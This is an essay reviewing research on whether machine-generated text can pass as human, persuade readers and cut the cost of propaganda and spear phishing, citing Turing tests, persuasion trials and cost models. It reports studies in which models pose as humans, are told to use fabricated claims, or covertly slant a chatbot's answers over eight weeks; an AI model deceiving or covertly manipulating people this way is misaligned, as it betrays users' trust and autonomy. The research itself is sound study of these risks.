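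In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used a harder version of the Turing test, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and must pick the person. They ran 1,023 games with students and paid online participants. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the person.

| Machine | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character | 73% |
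| Llama 3.1, told to play the same character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, told only to seem human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, told only to seem human | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told only to seem human | 21% |

ELIZA serves as a control here, as the deliberately bad articles did in the GPT-3 experiment. Judges usually recognized it as a machine, so they were paying attention.

Prompting GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang doubled its success in the Turing test. The test therefore measured the prompt as much as the model. Jones and Bergen reply that the distinction hardly matters, because developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. They are right about misuse, since anyone running fake accounts would give them personalities.

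Judges would pick a perfect imitation as the human 50% of the time. They picked the model 73% of the time, which means they could tell that the two partners were different but systematically chose the wrong one, as readers had with the Methodist story. Judges made small talk in 61% of games. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how their partner would react, or tried to override the model's instructions, but few tried either.

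### Some people can tell

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, found that some people could distinguish generated text from human text almost perfectly.

Russell and colleagues first asked five readers to judge 60 non-fiction articles, half from American publications such as the *New York Times* and half written by GPT-4o with matching headlines. Four of the readers rarely used language models or didn't use them for writing. They caught 57% of the generated articles but also mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as generated, which is close to guessing, though their confidence averaged 4 out of 5. The fifth reader edited machine-written text every day and got nearly everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did about as well. On average, the five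 experienced readers caught 93% of the generated articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones.

The five readers then judged 240 more articles, including some from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro. Some had been paraphrased, and others came from prompts meant to make the text sound more human. Across all 300 articles, the readers' majority vote was wrong once.

Voting improves accuracy when people make different mistakes. If five readers judge independently and each is right 90% of the time, their majority is right 99% of the time. If each is right 55% of the time, as readers were after the best training Clark and colleagues tested, the majority is right only 59% of the time. If each guesses at random, the majority is right 50% of the time. Individual experts were less reliable than their majority vote. One expert caught none of the 30 o1-pro articles that were meant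 to sound human, because that reader relied too heavily on informality as a sign of human writing.

The experts knew which words chat models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and they recognised formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that journalists repeat "says", while chat models use synonyms. The other readers were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone, and they expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when in fact machines write more grammatically.

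This explains how most people can fail at a task that a few find easy. The evidence is in the text, but it only helps someone who knows what it means, and most people have never had reason to learn. An average can't reveal the difference. If one reader in twenty were right 93% of the time and the rest guessed, the average would be 52%, the same as in the GPT-3 experiment. (That experiment may have had no such experts, since hardly anyone in 2020 had much practice.)

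Jones and Bergen found that judges who used chatbots every day were not consistently better at picking the human. This seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, but the experience that mattered in their study was using models specifically for writing and editing, not ordinary chatbot use. Their articles also ran to hundreds of words in more or less the default style of a chat model. Judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing test saw only a handful of short messages in which that style was disguised, so skill at recognising it would have been of little use.

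For the same reason, it might not have worked on GPT-2, which as a base model had no house style to speak of.

### Studies from 2026

Recent work mostly confirms that ordinary readers are bad at telling generated text from human text. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 504 people judge news fragments from seven models. People identified 58.4% of the machine-written fragments, but only 44.6% when the content was true. Answers that took longer than 34 seconds were right about a text's origin 56.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for faster answers. The researchers treat this difference as tentative because they did not account for the same person giving many answers. As people worked through more fragments, their accuracy at spotting false content fell from 71.2% to 60.9%, while their accuracy on origin stayed at about 56%.

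The same team's *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) concludes without qualification that readers cannot tell generated text from human text. This is stronger than the evidence allows, because about 98% of the texts came from language models, leaving little human writing for comparison. Readers who knew more about fake news were noticeably better at judging origin in *Can Humans Tell?*, but in *Interrupting the Chain* they were more suspicious and hardly any more accurate. Both papers used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 2, which are old by late-2026 standards.

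Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to tell generated text from human text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance on abstracts from their own field.

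Even so, readers have become more suspicious. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies Amazon customers who accuse books of being machine-written, but does not determine how many of them are right. Some may be frequent users of language models who can recognize generated text, while others may resemble the four inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment, who were confident but mistook half of the human-written articles for generated ones.

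### Which readers matter

Whether readers can tell generated text from human text depends on who is reading it. People reading a fake review or a comment on a government website are skimming and have no particular reason to wonder who wrote it. The quiz results probably overstate how often these readers notice generated text, because participants in every quiz are warned that they may see some. In 2019, GPT-2 was already good enough for short texts of this kind, although its longer stories often became incoherent, a weakness the chat models of 2026 no longer have.

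Zhang expected people to become harder to fool once they knew what language models could do. So far, awareness alone has mainly made people more suspicious. Suspicion offers some protection against false stories, but it also makes readers doubt honest writers.

Experts who can spot generated text matter more when a single discovery can do a lot of damage to a campaign. A journalist who recognises one generated article may expose the whole network of accounts behind it, and everyone who reads the exposé benefits. This is a weakness for a propaganda campaign that uses a chat model's default style.

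Detection by expert readers is much less of a problem for someone posting generated reviews in bulk. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, so a panel of five costs $10 per article. At that rate, checking 10,000 reviews would cost $100,000, far more than generating them. A two-sentence review also may not contain enough evidence for even an expert to tell whether it was generated.

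## Whether generated text changes minds

The second premise of the case for withholding GPT-2 is that generated text can mislead or persuade people. A person can believe a journalist wrote a generated article and find it credible without changing their mind. Kreps, McCain and Brundage saw this with GPT-2, whose stories about immigration did not change readers' attitudes. Researchers have since tested the premise on well over a hundred thousand people, nearly always with much better models than GPT-2.

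### What the experiments measure

In a typical experiment, researchers split participants at random into two groups. One group reads a persuasive text and the other, the control group, doesn't. Everyone then says how far they agree with a statement, and the persuasive effect is

effect = average agreement among readers − average agreement in the control group

If readers average 50 and the control group averages 44, the effect is 6 points. Because people are randomly assigned to read the text or not, the groups should otherwise be alike.

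Studies use "points" in two ways. Some researchers report the share of people who agree, so a 6-point effect means that six more people in every hundred agree. Others average everyone's position on a scale from 0 to 100, where a 6-point effect could mean that everyone moved 6 points or that one person in ten moved 60. It therefore makes little sense to rank the two kinds of result together.

Survey experiments leave out much of what affects persuasion outside a study. Researchers can guarantee that people see the text, which a propagandist can't. Participants also don't encounter it through an anonymous account or unfamiliar website, which might put them off. In most studies they answer questions within minutes of reading, so the results don't show how quickly the effect fades. People who agree with a statement also may not vote or spend money accordingly.

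In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce an interview with two Clemson University researchers by observing that Russian influence operations now mostly try to steer public conversation and seldom try to change anyone's beliefs. A fabricated story could steer conversation even if most of the people discussing it thought it was false, and an experiment that measured agreement would then find no effect.

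### GPT-3 against real propaganda

In 2021, Ben Buchanan and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. According to CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, GPT-3 excelled at writing many varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. It could expand a headline into a story, and did so more consistently after fine-tuning. In a small trial, it did reasonably well at rewriting news articles to fit a different worldview. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. With a person's help, it took only minutes to produce credible messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups.

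Those five results concern what GPT-3 could write, but for the sixth task CSET surveyed readers. The share opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they saw five short messages that GPT-3 wrote and people selected. That change could be small if few readers opposed sanctions at first, and it doesn't show whether a human propagandist would have done better.

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared real propaganda with articles generated by GPT-3. The six real articles came from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples, and generated three new articles. In December 2021, they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the main points.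 Each person answered for two topics after reading an article on each, and for the other four without reading one. The answers given without reading an article served as the control.

| Article | Share agreeing with its main point | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.4% | |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 points |
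| GPT-3, with a prompt edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% | 22.0 points |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
| GPT-3, edited prompt and best article on each topic | 52.7% | 28.3 points |

GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the propagandists', but the difference was no longer statistically significant after a person removed two of the 18.

The last row probably overstates how persuasive GPT-3 is. Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to pick the best of every three GPT-3 articles, but made no such selection for the original propaganda. Because the measurements are noisy, the highest of three will usually be an overestimate. A propagandist would also have to test the articles on readers to know which one to choose.

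An effect of around 20 points is very large for persuasion, and the choice of claims may explain much of it. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Few readers would have had an opinion about that before reading the article. But in the tweet experiment by Spitale and colleagues, people were looking for falsehoods, many of them famous myths, and seldom believed them. Several of the six claims that Goldstein and colleagues used were false or debatable, so their result is good evidence that generated text can mislead people about unfamiliar matters, but weaker evidence that it can change opinions people already hold.

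### Do larger models write more persuasive messages?

The best evidence on how single messages affect policy opinions comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They had 24 models write 720 arguments of about 200 words on ten American policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Each of 25,982 people then read one of these arguments, one of ten written by humans, or, in the control group, nothing.

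A message from a model of average size, 37.9 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.77 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of size, approximately as

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters ÷ 37.9 billion)

Each doubling of a model's size adds about 0.9 points, whether from 1 billion parameters to 2 billion or from 100 billion to 200 billion. A curve that levels off even sooner fitted the data slightly better. Under that curve, a model with ten times the 300 billion parameters assumed for GPT-4 would gain less than one point. None of the models did significantly better than the human-written messages, which earlier research had found persuasive.

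Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what made the larger models more persuasive. A message's length, readability, and emotional and moral language didn't predict its persuasiveness. The only predictor they found was whether the message was legible, stuck to the topic and argued for the correct side. Models whose messages met an average of two or fewer of these three requirements persuaded nobody, and once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference. The researchers warn that this analysis can't establish a cause. But if it is right, single messages have little room to improve, because the best models of 2024 already met all three requirements every time.

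The formula gives a rough estimate of how persuasive GPT-2 might have been, predicting an effect of about 1.7 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 probably did worse without human screening, because it had not been trained to follow instructions and its text often drifted off topic. Discarding the incoherent samples would have removed much of this handicap.

Persuasive text also became cheap to produce early on. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* that models with 7 to 13 billion parameters wrote messages about as persuasive as GPT-4's. They had trained these models to follow instructions using just 10,000 examples from a public dataset.

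### Conversation

OpenAI's 2019 warning was about text that someone posts or sends, such as news stories and reviews. The largest effects since then have come from conversations, in which a model can answer a particular person's objections.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) directly compared conversations with written messages. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, typically for about nine minutes. Some others read a 200-word message instead. Conversation was more persuasive than the written message by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages shifted opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

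In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, however, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute such contrary findings to smaller studies. That is plausible, since an advantage of three points is easy to miss without thousands of participants.

The British experiments also tested what makes a model more persuasive in conversation. The table gives the main results and the change in the share of the model's factual claims that were accurate.

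| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of an older version of the same size | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| A second model picks the reply likeliest to persuade (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to rely on facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Ten times the computing power in pretraining | +1.6 | Higher, if later training is the same |
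| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

Further training of a finished base model could therefore matter more than a tenfold increase in scale. It also helped small models. Picking replies in this way raised an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model of that size, and the developer's safeguards do not constrain someone who retrains it.

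The successful methods all got the model to make more factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

A model pushed to produce more facts also produces more false claims, but these seem to have been a by-product and not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. For the most persuasive combination of methods, they estimate an effect of 15.9 points, with 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

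In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A nine-minute conversation containing 22 claims falls somewhere between the two, because it gives reasons but hardly anybody can check that many in the time.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that models are persuasive in surveys. In an experiment with 12,988 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and all of them moved opinions on immigration more than human-made campaign material did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. Tadepalli's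 *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that, over nearly 20,000 of these conversations, the models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The models also got people to give more real money to charity, so the effect extends beyond survey answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also examines behaviour as well as attitudes.

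### Personal information

Many people expected language models to be most dangerous when they could tailor an argument to the reader. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to confirm this. Its 900 participants each debated either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

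The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when GPT-4 had the personal facts than in debates between two people (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). This means that when GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644). Without the facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a person, and human debaters did not benefit from having them.

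GPT-4 managed this even though about three in four of its opponents correctly guessed that they were debating an AI, so persuasion in this case did not require passing as human.

In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had to weaken their conclusion about personal information. They had originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal facts than without them. *Author Correction* (2026) traces that claim to a calculation error. With the error fixed, a difference as large as theirs would turn up by chance about 7% of the time if the facts had no effect, and the usual limit is 5%. Their experiment still suggests that GPT-4 can out-argue ordinary people, but it doesn't establish that the personal facts were the reason.

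Larger experiments point to a small benefit from personalization at most. In the British conversations, personal information added 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than one point. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write single messages for individual readers and found them no more persuasive than generic ones. After critics objected, they agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that this result did not rule out a benefit, since they had tried one model and one way of prompting it. Still, a propagandist without any data on individuals would seem to lose very little.

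### Eight weeks in the field

All of these researchers arranged for the persuasive text to reach its audience. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After giving the voters a month to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups.

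For some participants, the assistant spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. The other participants had an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those used in survey experiments.

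Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by about 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

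In the hidden-persuasion group, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. This rarity only partly explains the small effect. Being in the group raised the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who had one because of it was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.51), still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

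The same two models were more persuasive in an ordinary survey experiment about basic income, where Velez and colleagues found effects of 0.56 standard deviations for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 5. The need for subtlety limited what the models could say to the assistant's users, but those users still rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

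This experiment is closer to a test of a company that secretly slants its own chatbot than of somebody posting generated comments. Someone posting a fake comment doesn't have to wait for a natural opening, but readers can ignore the comment much more easily, so the tenfold gap may not apply to comments. With comments too, though, an effect measured after guaranteed exposure can shrink drastically when people choose what to read and discuss.

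### People who scroll past

A sceptic can therefore object that paid participants tell us little about people scrolling past a post. Goldstein and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished the survey in under three minutes, which would rule out someone looking at a phone on a bus. Tadepalli adds that every political campaign and intelligence agency now has access to models that beat expert persuaders, but that there is no evidence of such persuasion in the real world. Goldstein told Hanks, the editor of *The Debrief*, that using AI in a campaign does not prove that the campaign works. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) also treats the effect of foreign campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

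The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ordinary movement of opinion polls would hide a shift of one percentage point. But the objection about attention is right that propaganda has less effect on people who barely read it. If one in fifty people (an invented figure) who scroll past an article read it as carefully as a survey participant, the 19-point effect of GPT-3's propaganda would shrink to about 0.4 points among everyone who had the article on their screen.

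The best reply is that inattention weakens human propaganda too. The people who read the original articles were just as attentive as those who read GPT-3's, and GPT-3's unedited articles had 83% of the originals' effect. If both effects shrink fiftyfold outside the survey, GPT-3's is still 83% of the propagandist's. The objection is a reason to doubt that covert propaganda of any kind changes many minds, but it doesn't show that machine-written propaganda works much worse. An effect of 0.4 points would still be about 4,000 people if an operation could get its article in front of a million.

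A propagandist who switches to a language model should expect each text to persuade readers about as well as before. Any large advantage would have to come from quantity. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a model could expose people to many differently worded articles with the same message. The field experiment gives some reason to doubt that repetition adds much. People whose usual topics gave the assistant the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Both numbers are small, so the effect of hundreds of generated posts on the same reader remains untested.

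## What changes when writing costs almost nothing

The third premise of the case for withholding GPT-2 is that the work of writing had limited deception, and generated text reduces that work. Brown and colleagues made much the same claim when they presented GPT-3 in 2020. They wrote that many harmful activities "bottleneck on human beings to write sufficiently high quality text", and that a model that writes well could ease this limit.

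They also gave a reason to expect a smaller saving than this suggests. If a disinformation bot writes sensible posts 99% of the time and nonsense the rest, about 100 of every 10,000 posts are bad, but nobody knows which ones, so someone has to read them all. The operator can dismiss the writers but still has to pay an editor, so the saving depends on how much faster people can check a post than write one.

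### The price of a post

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer earns $20 an hour and writes five posts in that time, so each post costs $4. With a language model, the same person can instead check 25 drafts an hour, at $0.80 a draft. The cost of a usable post depends on how many drafts the writer has to read to find one. (The table ignores the cost of running the model, which is a few cents at most.)

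| Share of drafts that are usable | Drafts read per usable post | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $8.00 |
| 20% | 5 | $4.00 |
| 50% | 2 | $1.60 |
| 90% | 1.1 | $0.89 |
| 100% | 1 | $0.80 |

The model starts to save money once more than 20% of its drafts are usable. If half are usable, this writer saves three quarters as much as with a perfect model. But the price can't fall below $0.80 as long as someone reads every draft.

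Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out the general case for influence operations, which are campaigns to sway opinion that hide who is behind them. Using a model is cheaper than writing by hand when

(w ÷ αL + c) ÷ p < w ÷ L

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α is how many times faster that person can check drafts than write posts, c is the computing cost of a draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Because c is tiny, p must exceed roughly 1/α. In the example above, α is 5, so p must exceed roughly 20%.

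Musser based wages on job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations, whose writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post written by a person therefore cost about 44 cents on average. Musser assumed that checking a post is 2 to 10 times as fast as writing one, then ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

On average, a model became worth using when 25% of its drafts were usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). With 75% usable, the model cut writing costs by about two thirds, saving $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts. The estimated saving is very uncertain, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. It was only 30 cents a post because the writers were so badly paid.

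The break-even point depends almost entirely on α, and nobody had measured α for propaganda. Musser took the range for α from studies of programmers who accept or reject suggested code. A comment takes less time than code both to check and to write, so it is hard to say whether the range is too high or too low.

GPT-3 was probably well past the break-even point. About four in five of the false tweets that Spitale and colleagues requested were usable, as were nearly nine in ten of the propaganda articles that Goldstein and colleagues generated. It is less clear whether GPT-2 was past that point. OpenAI estimated that half of GPT-2's samples were reasonable, which would be enough. Kreps and McCain discarded most of its news stories in their first study, but some of those may have been usable.

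An operator can spend less than the cost of human review only by posting the model's output unchecked. Musser points out that this may work if the aim is only to distract, since a nonsensical post clutters a discussion as well as a sensible one does. It is riskier for an operator who has spent a year building a believable fake persona. Some operators evidently took the risk, because by 2023 networks of Twitter accounts had posted ChatGPT's stock refusals of their requests. By late 2026, an operator could also have a second model check the drafts, which would reduce the cost of a post to the cost of computing.

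Zelikman conceded in 2019 that governments could afford to build their own model like GPT-2, but Musser finds that they would seldom save money by building one just for propaganda. Spending $4.6 million on training, an estimate for GPT-3, would pay off only after about 410 million posts if the operator could instead fine-tune an open-weight model for $600. A state might still train its own model for other reasons and then also use it for propaganda.

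### Skill as a cost

Wages don't measure the knowledge a task requires. Uplift is what a misuser can do with a model beyond what they could do without it, and it includes work they previously lacked the skill to do.

The time a user spends learning to use a model can be counted as a one-time cost. In the invented example, a model with 90% usable drafts saves $3.11 a post. If the writer must first spend 40 hours learning to fine-tune it, worth $800 at the same wage, the model pays for itself after 258 posts. If the writer needs only an hour to learn to prompt it, it pays for itself after seven. Prompting therefore makes the biggest difference to people with small projects, who would never have recovered the cost of learning to fine-tune a model.

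Two studies by the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre, one of OpenAI's partners in 2019, show this change in extremist text between GPT-2 and GPT-3. For the GPT-2 study, the centre fine-tuned the model on a large collection of manifestos. According to McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine that a group without state backing could afford. The model's output was convincing, but it all sounded like a manifesto, and a model trained on one ideology was hard to switch to another.

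McGuffie and Newhouse did not train GPT-3 themselves. They put a few short texts in the prompt, and GPT-3 continued in the same ideology and format, including forum discussions with several voices. Every sample they published came from the first or second attempt, so they had not searched through hundreds of outputs for a good one. GPT-3 could also give a good deal of accurate information about obscure extremist groups. Its answers about one conspiracy theory were neutral and mostly correct when the prompt contained no examples, but after a few slanted examples it answered as a believer would.

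Most of this was few-shot use, so the user still needed some suitable texts to start from, which any member of an extremist forum has. But the user no longer needed a large dataset or the knowledge of how to train on it. The money saved was trivial by comparison, since 12 hours on a modest machine had never cost much.

McGuffie and Newhouse judged the output themselves, as specialists, and did not test whether it would radicalise anyone. They had to use GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, whose safeguards they considered strong, and they worried mainly about copies without safeguards. Anyone can now download models much stronger than GPT-3. But extremist movements may not have been short of writers, since they tend to have members who will write propaganda for free. A model helps more when those members lack a skill, such as writing in a foreign language. GPT-3 could often write coherent Russian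 posts from a description in English.

### Emails written for one person

Fraud is easier to measure than propaganda because researchers can count how many people click a link. Several controlled trials have tested phishing emails, and the most interesting ones concern spear phishing, in which the sender tailors the email to its recipient.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 volunteers, mainly through universities. The volunteers gave their field of work and expected marketing emails, not phishing. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. Ordinary spam got 12% of its recipients to click. An email written by human experts got 54% to click, and so did emails from an automated system that looked up each person online and wrote to them individually.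 When a person could correct the system's work, 56% clicked.

With groups this small, equal click rates are weak evidence of equal skill. The margin of error on the comparison between the experts and the system is about 28 percentage points in either direction. (The journal version, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, has the same participants and click rates, so it does not count as a second trial.)

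The costs differed far more than the click rates. The researchers did the system's job by hand for four targets, which took an average of 34 minutes per target. The automated version cost about four cents per target. The researchers spent 10 of those minutes writing and about 23 finding out about the person, so automating only the writing would have saved less than a third of the work. GPT-2 could write but not search the web, so a fraudster using it would still have had to do most of the job.

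Heiding and colleagues estimated how this affects a fraudster's profits. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, a rate they borrowed from ordinary online marketing because they had no better figure. At a click rate of 54%, an email is then worth about $1.73. Half an hour of work costs more than that even at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, so tailoring emails by hand makes sense only for unusually lucrative targets. An automated email costs a few cents, which makes nearly anyone worth targeting. The researchers conclude that automation can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large.

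This comparison is flawed because the profit estimate counts half an hour of the experts' work for each recipient. The experts wrote only one email, about a research project broad enough to interest everyone in their group of 25, and sent it to all of them. That works out to 72 seconds per recipient, which makes their method much cheaper than tailoring each email by hand. The researchers reply that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience. That is plausible, but their trial did not test it, and within the trial a well-chosen template did as well as individually tailored emails.

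Larger trials test a model's writing separately from its tailoring of messages. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a trial of the writing on about 9,000 employees of one educational organisation, using a handful of templates for emails that appear to come from a colleague. The machine-written emails worked as well as the human-written ones, and sometimes better.

The best evidence on tailoring comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with a German university's security office to send one email to each of about 7,700 staff as part of the university's regular training. They used small open-weight models, running on their own hardware, to look through web pages about each person and write the tailored emails.

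| Email | Recipients who clicked | Work or cost per email |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | One text for everyone |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 3.7% | One text for everyone |
| Tailored by small open-weight models | 10.0% | About $0.03 |
| Tailored by a researcher | 24.2% | 7 minutes |

The models did not write better generic emails than a person, which agrees with the trial on 9,000 employees. Tailoring helped, but less than the table suggests, because only people with public information online could receive a tailored email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. When Czybik and colleagues sent generic emails to people with public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, or about 6% on average. Tailoring by the models therefore raised the click rate from roughly 6% to 10%, rather than almost tripling it.

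The researcher who tailored emails by hand got more than twice as many clicks as the models, a gap too large to be chance even with only 99 emails delivered. But each email took seven minutes, or $2.33 of labor at $20 an hour, so each click cost nearly $10. Each click on the models' emails cost about 30 cents, roughly a thirtieth as much.

More information about a person did not make the models more effective. Among the third of recipients with the most material online, only 6.3% clicked, about half the rate among the rest. The models tended to reduce long profiles to vague statements, while short profiles gave them a few definite facts to use. People with a large public presence may also be warier of strangers' emails. Stronger models might do better, and ChatGPT did write better profiles in a small side trial. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which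 would tend to reduce clicks, but it had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which would tend to increase them.

### Is writing what deceivers lack?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown, because misinformation was never limited by the supply of writing. False stories were plentiful long before language models, and most of them found few readers. Their spread depends on how many people want to read them and how many the author can reach. When many false stories already compete for the same readers, new ones will mostly add to that competition.

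They also answer two objections. The first is that the new stories will be better written. *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of their paper, argues that polish may make stories seem less authentic. The second is that a model can tailor its stories. The summary argues that tailoring also requires a way to deliver each version to the right person, which a language model does not provide, and that most people pay little attention to such messages anyway. Simon and Altay reach the same conclusion about election campaigns in *Generative AI and elections*.

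On Musser's figures, if writing makes up a tenth of a campaign's budget, cutting its cost by two thirds saves less than 7% of the total. Musser concedes that maintaining fake accounts often costs more than producing what they post. The budget of Russia's Internet Research Agency suggests a larger share for labour. The agency reportedly had $10 million in 2014, with half set aside for cash payments, which Musser takes to be mostly salaries. Even if every employee had been a writer, which they were not, a model would have saved a third of the budget, which is useful but would not transform what the agency could do.

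The objection is strong for a single false news story, which is quick to write but still has to find an audience. It is weaker for a stream of posts from many accounts, because the quality of the writing affects how many people they reach. Investigators often identify a network of fake accounts by noticing that they post the same text. Varied text removes that clue, so the accounts may last longer and reach more people. Platforms can still use clues outside the text, such as posting times.

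Above all, the objection assumes that readers can choose what to read. The emails in the phishing trials arrived in work inboxes, addressed by name, and the senders needed no audience beyond a list of staff. The senders got the information for tailoring them from ordinary web searches, which found something on 52% of the university's employees. Government agencies, legislators' offices and employers are in a similar position, because reading what strangers send them is part of their job. For text of this kind, where each piece has its own reader, the work of writing was a limit, and the third premise holds.

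### Writing as proof of effort

When writing takes little effort, it also tells readers less about the writer, even if nobody lies. Readers have long learned something from the trouble a person took to write. A voter who spends an evening on a letter probably cares about the subject, and an applicant whose letter discusses the details of a job has probably read the advertisement. Economists call this a costly signal, following work by Michael Spence in 1973.

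A written signal, such as a tailored job application, works only if it costs some people more than others to produce. Suppose a tailored application improves an applicant's chances by an amount worth $3 to them. Writing one takes a capable programmer $1 worth of time, but it takes a weak one $5 worth, because they need longer to understand what the job involves. Only the capable programmer writes one, so the employer can tell the two apart. If a language model cuts the cost to a cent for both, both will send one, and the employer can no longer use the applications to choose between them, even if both are completely honest.

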